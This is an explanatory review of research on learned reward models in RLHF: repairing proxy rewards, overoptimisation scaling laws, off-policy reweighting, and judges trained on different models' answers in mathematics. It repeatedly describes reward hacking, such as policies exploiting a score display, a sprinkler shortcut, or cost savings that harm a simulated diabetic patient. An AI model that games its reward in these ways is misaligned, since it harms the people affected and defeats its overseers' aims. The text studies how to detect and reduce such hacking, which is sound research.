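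In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward model relied mainly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. (Ibarz and colleagues had blacked out the score in their games to prevent this.) When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the model's output became much noisier, and the return of policies trained on it fell from 712 to 540. But the return of policies trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934. The learned reward was therefore a poor substitute for the true reward even with the display present, but it was still somewhat useful without the display.

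### Repairing a reward written by hand

A reward formula written by a person gives a score to every situation, including those that no recording contains, though some of the scores may be wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from such a *proxy reward* and use preferences to learn only a correction $g$:

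$$\hat r = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

Each round trains a policy on the current $\hat r$. A judge then compares recordings of this policy with recordings of a *reference policy*, which might be an older policy or one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The correction is trained on all the preferences collected so far, with two penalties added to the Bradley-Terry loss. One penalty discourages changing the score of either recording when the proxy ranks the pair correctly. The other discourages changing the preferred recording's score when the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, so the correction mainly lowers the score of the rejected recording.

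Suppose the proxy gives routes A, B and C scores of 9, 7 and 2, but B is actually best, followed by C and then A. The reference policy takes C. The first policy takes A, and the judge prefers C. Lowering A's score below 2 leaves B with the highest score, so the next policy takes the best route after a single comparison. Raising C's score above 9 would also have matched the judge's preference, but the next policy would then have taken C, like the reference policy, and never tried B.

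The same rule can leave a better option undiscovered. If a fourth route, D, is the best but has a proxy score of 5, the repaired reward still ranks B highest. The judge agrees with the proxy's ranking of B above C, so nothing prompts a further correction.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, again with a simulated judge: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, merging vehicles onto a motorway, and watering tomatoes in a grid world. The method matched or beat every alternative within the number of preferences allowed. With nine runs per method, it was significantly better than each alternative at some point in every task except vehicle merging.

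One alternative also learned a correction but compared the current policy's recordings with one another. The tomato task shows why this on-policy method worked poorly. The proxy gives a high reward for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered, so the first policy goes straight there. In some recordings, it waters more tomatoes along the way, and the judge correctly prefers those recordings. The correction then raises the reward along that route, the next policy stays on it, and the tomatoes elsewhere in the grid never appear in a comparison.

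When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used pairs from the current policy for half the comparisons, early progress was worse in the tomato and pandemic tasks, but the pandemic policy eventually became better than the one trained with the standard method. Performance was largely unchanged when they replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised one. They conclude that a reference policy is useful because it covers situations that the current policy neglects, and that it doesn't need to perform well itself.

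### Retraining on a repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ran the test that McKinney and colleagues had called for. They trained new policies on the repaired rewards, using different random seeds, and got near-optimal performance in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. The repair procedure may partly explain this, because in these three tasks it restarted the policy from the reference policy in every round. The reward had therefore already been used to train several policies from the same starting point.

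They also trained the new policies for longer than any policy had trained during the repair. Performance did not drop in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but in the insulin task it eventually got worse. The original proxy there counted the cost of treatment, and policies trained on it saved money in ways that harmed the patient's health. The repair had corrected this well enough for policies with the usual amount of training, but not for those with substantially more.

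It is unclear why the insulin policy declined. Longer training may have led it to a flaw in the reward that no policy had reached during the repair, so no judge had compared examples of it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used in the repair. Their advice implies that the reward's reliability depends partly on how long a policy trains, so someone who wants to train a stronger policy should collect new preferences as it improves.

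### Judgements that change with the policy

The relearning and repair experiments used simulated judges who applied one fixed reward, but people may judge an action relative to what the agent usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports evidence of this. Whether a trainer gave positive or negative feedback for a decision depended partly on the learner's current policy.

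Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to run. Falling is worth 0, walking 5 and running 10, and the trainer rates each attempt by how far it is above or below the robot's current average:

$$\text{rating} = \text{worth of the attempt} - \text{current average}$$

Early in training, the robot falls 60% of the time and walks 40%, for an average of 2. Later it walks 20% of the time and runs 80%, for an average of 9.

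| Attempt | Worth | Early rating | Late rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0 | −2 | does not occur |
| Walk | 5 | +3 | −4 |
| Run | 10 | does not occur | +1 |

The trainer praises walking early and criticises it later, and both ratings are reasonable at the time. But a reward model trained to predict the pooled ratings from the attempt alone will learn the average rating for each kind of attempt. With 100 ratings from each period, walking averages 0.67 and running 1, so a true difference of 5 shrinks to 0.33. With 200 early ratings and 100 late ones, walking averages 1.6 and running still 1, so the reward model scores walking higher even though the trainer never preferred it.

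Comparisons avoid part of this problem. If a person compares a walk with a run and subtracts the same average from both, the average cancels and the person still prefers the run at any stage. But the clips in Christiano and colleagues' loop generally began in different situations, and a person may make allowances for that. They might prefer a clip of the robot recovering well from a stumble to one of it running a little slower than usual. The two clips then have different baselines, which don't cancel. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 that argue for modelling people's preferences relative to the agent's current behaviour.

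Something similar may have happened when Ibarz and colleagues used human judges. The judges tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference would make sense while an agent was starting to learn, but the reward model kept rewarding those movements, and the agents got stuck repeating them.

Giving old labels less weight would reduce the effect of outdated praise but also weaken the comparisons of clumsy behaviour that a new agent needs. A developer could instead record which version of the policy each rating refers to. In the running example, adding the average for each period, 2 for early ratings and 9 for late ones, recovers the true values of 0, 5 and 10. A developer would not know those averages in advance, but could estimate the difference between them from attempts that occur in both periods. Walking gets +3 early and −4 late,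 so the average must have risen by 7.

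## Summaries and chat: correcting a reward model as the policy moves

In Christiano and colleagues' training process, people kept comparing clips while the agent learned. Developers of language models often collect all their labels before reinforcement learning begins, using answers from the starting policy. The labels remain accurate for those answers, but the policy writes such answers less often as training continues. Developers can respond by giving more weight to the old answers that the current policy would still write, or by paying for new labels.

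### How far a fixed reward model can take a policy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when training against a fixed reward model starts to do harm. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, and treated the gold model's scores as the truth.

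They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the current one. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

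The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets the later loss, and both differ between the two methods. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and returns to zero when $d$ is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after drawing up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

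More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also overoptimise, even without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits their win rates when GPT-4 is the judge.

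Collecting more comparisons of the starting policy's answers helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain $\Delta$ in a simplified model:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve increases only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$.

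They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gain with an $R^2$ of 0.992, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, so it doesn't cover comparisons of answers from a policy that earlier labels have already improved.

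### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the old comparisons but give each one a weight. The technique is called importance weighting, and its aim is to estimate the loss that the reward model would have on pairs from the current policy. For a prompt $x$, this loss is

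$$\sum_{y_c,\,y_r} \pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)\,P(y_c \succ y_r\mid x)\,\ell_\theta(y_c,y_r)$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on one pair. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)$ turns the sum into an average over pairs from the starting policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[\,w(y_c)\,w(y_r)\,\ell_\theta(y_c,y_r)\,\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

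The raters' choice probabilities need no correction, assuming people judge a pair the same way regardless of the current policy. This assumption would fail if trainers rated behaviour relative to what the learner usually does.

Suppose a policy writes factual and chatty answers. At the start 80% of its answers are factual, and after some training 80% are chatty. A factual answer then has a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a chatty one has a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. In every pair, one answer is 100 words longer than the other. The extra words add useful detail to factual answers but only padding to chatty ones.

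| Pair | Share of old pairs | Weight | Share after weighting | Raters choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factual answers | 64% | 1/16 | 4% | 88% |
| One of each | 32% | 1 | 32% | 50% |
| Two chatty answers | 4% | 16 | 64% | 12% |

The weighted shares are the same as they would be in new pairs from the current policy. Suppose the reward model can use only length. Raters chose the longer answer in about 73% of the old pairs, so without weights the model adds 1 point for every 100 words. With weights, the longer answer wins only 27% of the time, so the model subtracts 1 point for every 100 words. A policy that now writes mostly chatty answers would learn to pad them under the unweighted model and to trim them under the weighted one.

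### When the weights help

The weights matter in this example because the reward model is too simple to learn that length helps factual answers and hurts chatty ones. A larger model could represent both effects, and with enough comparisons it would learn them from the unweighted pairs. The expected loss on any pair is lowest when the model predicts the raters' true choice probability, so a model that does this for every pair minimizes the total loss, whatever positive weights the pairs carry.

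If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences and the old answers cover the new ones, training is *consistent* with or without weights, meaning that it reaches the right answer given unlimited data. Ackermann and colleagues argue that ordinary training is inconsistent after the first policy update, but they assume that the reward model generally can't represent the true reward.

They built a small demonstration where this assumption clearly holds. A policy chose points on a plane with a wavy reward, and the reward model had a single hidden layer of four units. With a fixed reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. When they retrained the reward model with weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible reward within three rounds.

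A reward model with a billion parameters can represent far more than that, but it may still have too little data to learn the raters' preferences everywhere. In that case, weighting the old pairs directs training towards the errors that matter for the current policy, but the model effectively learns from fewer examples. In the table, 4 of every 100 old pairs carry 64% of the total weight. A common measure of effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, comes to about 9, so the 100 weighted pairs are worth roughly 9 new ones.

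Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's excess loss that shows the same drawback. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. A largest weight of 16 would therefore require about 256 times as many pairs as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

Reweighting also cannot add answers that the starting policy never wrote. The weight is always defined, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, but a rare answer may not appear in the data. If the starting policy writes a certain kind of answer once in a million times and the current policy writes it half the time, there is only about a 43% chance that even one such answer appears in 278,496 pairs, the number Ackermann and colleagues used. If one does, its weight is 500,000, and the reward model learns almost entirely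 from that pair.

### Results on summaries and chat

Ackermann and colleagues call their method off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). It works in rounds:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the starting policy, label them, and train a reward model with every weight equal to 1.
2. Train the policy on this reward model for 100,000 samples, with a penalty for moving away from the policy as it was at the start of the round.
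3. Calculate the weight of every old pair under the new policy, and retrain the reward model on the same labels.
4. Reset the value function, or critic, which estimates future reward, and return to step 2.

The derivation implies retraining the reward model after every policy update, which would take far too much compute. Retraining more often than every 100,000 samples also led to worse policies. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

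The experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs and judged the results. The win rate is how often the gold model scored an answer above the dataset's reference answer.

The main baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a fixed reward model. The others were DPO, weighted preference optimisation (WPO) and RLP-SPG. WPO weights the DPO loss by the current policy's probability of each answer, without dividing by the starting policy's probability. If each kind of answer in the earlier table counted as a single answer, WPO would give the three rows shares of 25%, 50% and 25% instead of 4%, 32% and 64%. RLP-SPG samples new answers and groups those with the same meaning. It then labels an answer from the largest group as better than one from another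 group, without using a judge.

| | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| PPO | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
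| RLP-SPG | 57.1% | 72.8% | not run | not run | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

(For the largest model, a related algorithm called GRPO took the place of PPO.)

After three rounds, OCRM beat the best baseline by 8 to 11 points on summaries but by only 1 or 2 on chat. The first column averages three runs and the others come from one run each. Results were similar when GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the summaries and judged them, with PPO winning 57.0% of the time and three rounds of OCRM winning 70.4%. Retraining the reward model added about a fifth to the running time.

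It is less clear that the weights produced these gains. Raw weights on long answers vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them in the language-model experiments:

$$w = \left(\frac{P}{0.9\,P_1 + 0.1\,P}\right)^{0.001}$$

$P$ and $P_1$ are the pair's probabilities under the current and starting policies. The fraction cannot exceed 10, so no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986. Pairs whose probability has fallen much further have lower weights, but for many pairs this must be close to retraining without weights.

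OCRM also changes the KL penalty. Ordinary PPO keeps the policy near the starting policy, whereas OCRM measures the distance afresh in each round, which lets the policy move further. Ackermann and colleagues tested this change separately in single runs on summaries. PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the new penalty 67.5%, two rounds of OCRM 68.6% and three rounds 71.7%. The new penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Compared with PPO with the new penalty, two rounds of OCRM gained 1.1 points, which is less than the usual variation between runs in the main experiment. Three rounds gained 4.2 points, which is more suggestive.

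A weaker penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than OCRM. The paper does not compare OCRM with a reward model retrained with equal weights. Retraining alone might help, because a new reward model may not share all the accidental errors that the policy has begun to exploit. It would also be useful to compare OCRM with retraining on new labels from the gold model, which are easy to get in this set-up. That would show how much of the benefit of new labels OCRM can get from the old ones.

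OCRM also needs the starting policy's probability for every answer in the training set. A developer who trains on other models' answers, as in the next section, may not have those probabilities.

### A bound on the error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the same probability ratio to limit how wrong a reward model can be about a new policy. With rewards between 0 and 1,

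$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[r^*]\,\Big| \;\le\; C(\pi)\,\sqrt{L}, \qquad C(\pi) = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r^*$ is the true one. $D_\pi$ is the distribution of prompts and answers under the current policy, and $D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution behind the reward model's training data. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much $D_\pi$ differs from $D_{\text{train}}$. The *coverage coefficient* $C(\pi)$ is the root mean square of the ratio $D_\pi/D_{\text{train}}$ over the training distribution, and $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on that distribution. The error in the current policy's average score is at most the reward model's root mean squared error on the training distribution, $\sqrt{L}$, multiplied by $C(\pi)$.

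The proof rewrites the average error under the current policy as a weighted average over the training distribution. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds this average by a product of two terms, one for the weights and one for the errors.

For the factual and chatty answers, the mean squared weight is $0.8 \times 0.25^2 + 0.2 \times 4^2 = 3.25$, so the coefficient is about 1.8. If the typical error on old answers is 0.1, the current policy's average score is off by at most 0.18. For the once-in-a-million answers that the policy now writes half the time, the coefficient is about 500 and the bound is 50, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. If the current policy writes answers that had no chance of appearing in the training data, the bound doesn't apply.

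Prompts can shift as well as answers, for instance when users start asking about new subjects. Tang and colleagues show that the overall coefficient is at most the product of a coefficient for prompts and a coefficient for answers. A reward model can therefore lose coverage even if the policy never changes.

The bound implies that a developer should reduce the error on the training distribution or collect data closer to what the current policy writes. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't determine how many preference labels to buy or when to replace old ones. A developer also can't calculate the bound from comparisons, because $L$ is the distance from the true reward, and Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt. The bound covers the worst case, so a large coefficient doesn't prove that the reward model is wrong. A model that has learned the right criterion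 may still rank unfamiliar answers well.

### Collecting new labels

New labels can cover answers that the starting policy never wrote. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels at each stage, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\, d\log k$$

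so fresh labels add $\beta d \log k$. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $d = 5$, four stages would add about 1.4 to the gold score. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. It must also fail for very large $k$, since the gain cannot grow for ever. Repeated rounds have since become part of large training runs. Meta's Llama 3 went through several rounds of sampling and further training, as Ackermann and colleagues note.

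Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how few labels such a process needs. Their "expert" stands for a person but is a stronger language model, which writes a critique of each answer and gives it a score out of 100. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories for Claude Opus 4.1 to grade. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in alignment research for Claude Opus 4.5 to grade. The reward model, or *proxy*, was another copy of the model in training. In one version of the method, it learned from critiques in its prompt:

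1. Turn some of the expert's critiques into grading instructions for the proxy.
2. Train the policy on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
3. Ask the expert to grade about 100 of the policy's new answers.
4. If the expert's scores have not fallen significantly, return to step 2. If they have, collect critiques of new answers and return to step 1.

Ye and Benton stopped at the first clear sign of overoptimisation because they found it difficult to reverse. In another version, they fine-tuned the proxy on the critiques and scores, and collected new grades at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

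For comparison, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows what share of that gain each method recovered and how many times fewer expert grades it needed.

| | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no expert critiques | 8% | 39% |
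| Critiques in the proxy's prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on critiques and scores | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The version that stops at overoptimisation was therefore less effective. For stories, it used about 3,000 grades, and rewriting the instructions after the first update brought little further improvement. For research plans, it did no better than a proxy given no critiques. The most efficient fine-tuned version for stories began with 3,000 grades and added 1,500 every 500 steps. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a language model's grades may be easier to imitate than a person's.

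Fresh labels alone did not prevent overoptimisation. When the proxy for stories learned only from the expert's scores, each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised within 200 steps every time. When the proxy learned from the same number of full critiques, overoptimisation took much longer to appear. A critique gives the reasons a story is weak, so fewer criteria may fit the grades.

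Ye and Benton also trained a new policy for stories from scratch on the fine-tuned proxy from each round. The proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the starting policy's, but after several hundred steps of policy training, the later proxies agreed with the expert better than the earlier ones. New policies recovered the whole gain with the proxies from the second and third rounds, but not with the proxy from the first, which was fine-tuned only on the starting policy's answers.

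This is direct evidence that grades on the starting policy's answers were not enough, though the later proxies had also learned from more grades in total. To test whether the number of grades explains the difference, one could train the first proxy on as many grades as the later ones, all on the starting policy's answers. If Aouad and colleagues' formula also holds for grades of this kind, the extra grades would help only a little.

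## Mathematics: one judge trained on the answers of three models

A cleaner test than Ye and Benton's comparison of proxies would keep the reward model and training procedure the same and change only which model wrote the answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test by training three copies of a judge, each on a different language model's answers, then using each copy to train the same small policy in mathematics.

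### Training the judge

The judge is Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. It reads a problem and one answer, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect, which serves as the reward. The policy is Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model from the same series. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the on-policy judge as follows:

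1. Collect problems whose answers a simple program can't reliably check, such as those that ask for a matrix or a piecewise function.
2. Sample 16 answers to each problem from Qwen3-1.7B.
3. Have GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, label each answer correct or incorrect.
4. Balance the two labels, which left 18,774 examples.
5. Train the judge by reinforcement learning, with 1 point for a verdict that matches the label and 0 otherwise.

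For the two off-policy judges, the answers came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model from Meta, or from Qwen3-8B, which is stronger than the policy.

Balancing correct and incorrect answers stops the judge from scoring well by always giving the more common verdict. If a model solves one problem in ten, a judge that calls every answer incorrect is right 90% of the time on a random sample of the model's answers, but only 50% of the time on a balanced one. Balancing also makes the on-policy examples unrepresentative of the policy's answers. A weak model's correct answers come mostly from easy problems, and a strong model's mistakes come mostly from hard ones. The three judges therefore probably learned from different mixes of problems as well as from different models' answers.

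Each judge then scored the policy's attempts at 3,000 problems for up to 1,000 training steps, without seeing reference answers. The judges did not change during this stage, so even the "on-policy" judge had learned only from answers the policy wrote before it started to improve.

### Results on five contests

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the trained policies on five sets of contest problems: two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), two of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and one Brown University contest (BRUMO). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which they describe as averages over 16 attempts at each problem.

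| Judge used to train the policy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 45.22 | 36.20 | 49.78 | 23.30 | 21.44 | 35.20 |
| Untrained Qwen3-32B | 54.38 | 43.53 | 53.76 | 26.70 | 31.02 | 41.88 |
| Trained on the policy's answers | 57.91 | 44.17 | 54.16 | 33.30 | 27.50 | 43.41 |
| Trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers | 57.09 | 44.37 | 48.96 | 26.87 | 28.12 | 41.08 |
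| Trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | 54.99 | 45.82 | 50.00 | 23.55 | 27.71 | 40.41 |

Most of the improvement came from using Qwen3-32B as a judge without any further training, which raised the average by 6.7 points. Training the judge on the policy's answers added 1.5 points. Training it on another model's answers made the policy slightly worse than not training the judge.

All three judges had become more accurate on held-out answers from the model they were trained on. Llama's answers were the easiest to judge and Qwen3-8B's the hardest, so training on neither easier nor harder answers helped. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the off-policy judges' improvement did not carry over to the policy's answers. Giving all three judges the same Qwen3-1.7B answers and comparing their accuracy would test this directly.

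### How much the averages can support

The on-policy judge had the best average but came first on only three of the five contests. It produced the worst of the four trained policies on HMMT 2025, and both off-policy judges did better than it on AIME 2025.

HMMT 2024 has a large effect on the averages. Without it, they are 45.9 for the on-policy judge, 45.7 for the untrained one and 44.6 for both off-policy ones. The on-policy judge's lead shrinks to 0.2 points over the untrained judge and 1.3 points over the off-policy ones. Three of the HMMT 2024 scores (23.3, 26.7 and 33.3) match whole numbers of problems out of 30 (7, 8 and 10). Averages over 16 attempts would rarely do so, so these scores may come from fewer attempts.

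Each average comes from 16 attempts at each of 150 problems, so chance in the answers alone gives it a standard error of up to 1 point, and gives the difference between two averages a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The table doesn't measure how much the results would also vary between training runs with different random seeds. The results are therefore moderate evidence that on-policy examples are better than off-policy ones for this policy, and weak evidence that training the judge on on-policy examples is better than not training it.

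The result may also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) compares trained and untrained judges with 4 billion parameters, using each to train a policy of the same size, and reports the policies' Elo ratings. Among judges that reason before giving a verdict, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the untrained judge's policy at 542. Among judges that give only a verdict, the trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476.

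Mistakes in the labels could matter too. In a separate experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy using different programs to check its answers against a reference. On 168 difficult cases that people had labelled, one checker agreed with the human labels 83% of the time, and training with it lowered the policy's average score from 13.3 to 9.5. GPT-OSS-120B agreed 95% of the time, and training with it raised the average to 31.8. GPT-OSS-120B also labelled all the answers in the three-source comparison, so its errors would bias that result only if it judged some models' answers more accurately than others.

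### A judge no stronger than its policy

On-policy examples did not help when the judge was as weak as the policy. Aggarwal and colleagues also had Qwen3-1.7B judge its own answers during policy training. With an untrained judge, the policy's contest average rose from 35.20 to 38.84. When they first trained the judge on its own answers, using the same recipe, the average rose only to 37.79. On a set of physics problems, the policy scored 17.84 with the untrained judge and 15.11 with the trained one, slightly below its starting score of 15.57.

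Training barely improved the small judge's accuracy on held-out answers but improved the 32-billion-parameter judge's by 10 percentage points. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap in ability between judge and policy. A model that makes a mistake because it misunderstands a theorem may accept the same mistake when it checks the answer. Training on verdicts might not correct this, because a correct guess earns the same point as finding the error, and with two balanced labels a guess is right half the time.

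The comparison covers only two sizes of judge, so it doesn't show how large the gap must be. The policy can improve without a gap, since the untrained 1.7B judge added 3.6 points. A larger judge also isn't always better. Untrained GPT-OSS-120B brought the policy to 41.29, slightly less than untrained Qwen3-32B did.

### RewardBench 2 and training results

The off-policy judges passed tests on their own kind of data but were less useful in training. Similarly, a reward model can rank high on a public benchmark and still help little in training. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained their policy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as the best public reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The policy's average score rose only from 35.20 to 35.96, less than when the policy judged itself. The Skywork model returns a score without written reasoning, so this difference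 may be due more to the type of judge than to its training examples.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the model scores four answers, one of them correct, and gets credit if the correct answer has the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Five parts of the benchmark cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these, a good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

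Malik and colleagues compared these scores with results from two uses of a reward model. For best-of-N sampling, they used 16 answers to each prompt from the model Tulu 3 8B SFT. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the answers they chose was 0.87.

They used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. The table groups the reward models by the language model they were built from and the preference pairs they learned from. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the PPO scores.

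| Built from | Training pairs | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu pairs, some with Skywork pairs added | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu pairs with deliberately corrupted labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu pairs, some with Skywork pairs added | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

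The benchmark identified the bad reward models but was little use for choosing among the decent ones. In the first row, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark corresponds to about 1 point after PPO. A policy trained by DPO on the Tulu pairs scored 60.3, about the same as these PPO scores.

The Llama-based reward models scored highest both on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection. In PPO, however, they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the first group. Malik and colleagues found the same gap with a weaker KL penalty.

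Best-of-16 sampling can only choose among answers that the policy already writes fairly often. PPO can make rare answers common, so it has more opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes. This may explain why the same reward models did well in best-of-16 sampling and badly in PPO, though Malik and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned versions of the same Llama base model, so they differ less than people imply when they summarise this result as a warning against reward models from another model family. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that split text into the same units as Tulu, because mixing formats is complicated, so they did not run PPO with a reward model from an unrelated family.

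### Shared origin is not the same as on-policy data

Malik and colleagues call the Llama-based reward models "off-policy" because of the weights those models started from, whereas in the mathematics experiment the term refers to which model wrote the training answers. Three comparisons suggest that the two findings have different causes.

In one comparison within the PPO experiment, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from both starting points on the same data, the Tulu pairs alone, for one pass at the same learning rate. The policy reached 59.5 and 60.3 with the two reward models built from Tulu, and 56.4 with the one built from Llama Instruct. The Tulu pairs included answers from the starting policy, so all three reward models learned from on-policy examples, but this did not make up for the difference in starting point.

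In the mathematics experiment, all three trained judges instead started from the same model, Qwen3-32B, so only their training examples can explain the differences between them. The judge trained on Qwen3-8B's answers had the lowest average, although its examples came from the same model family as the policy.

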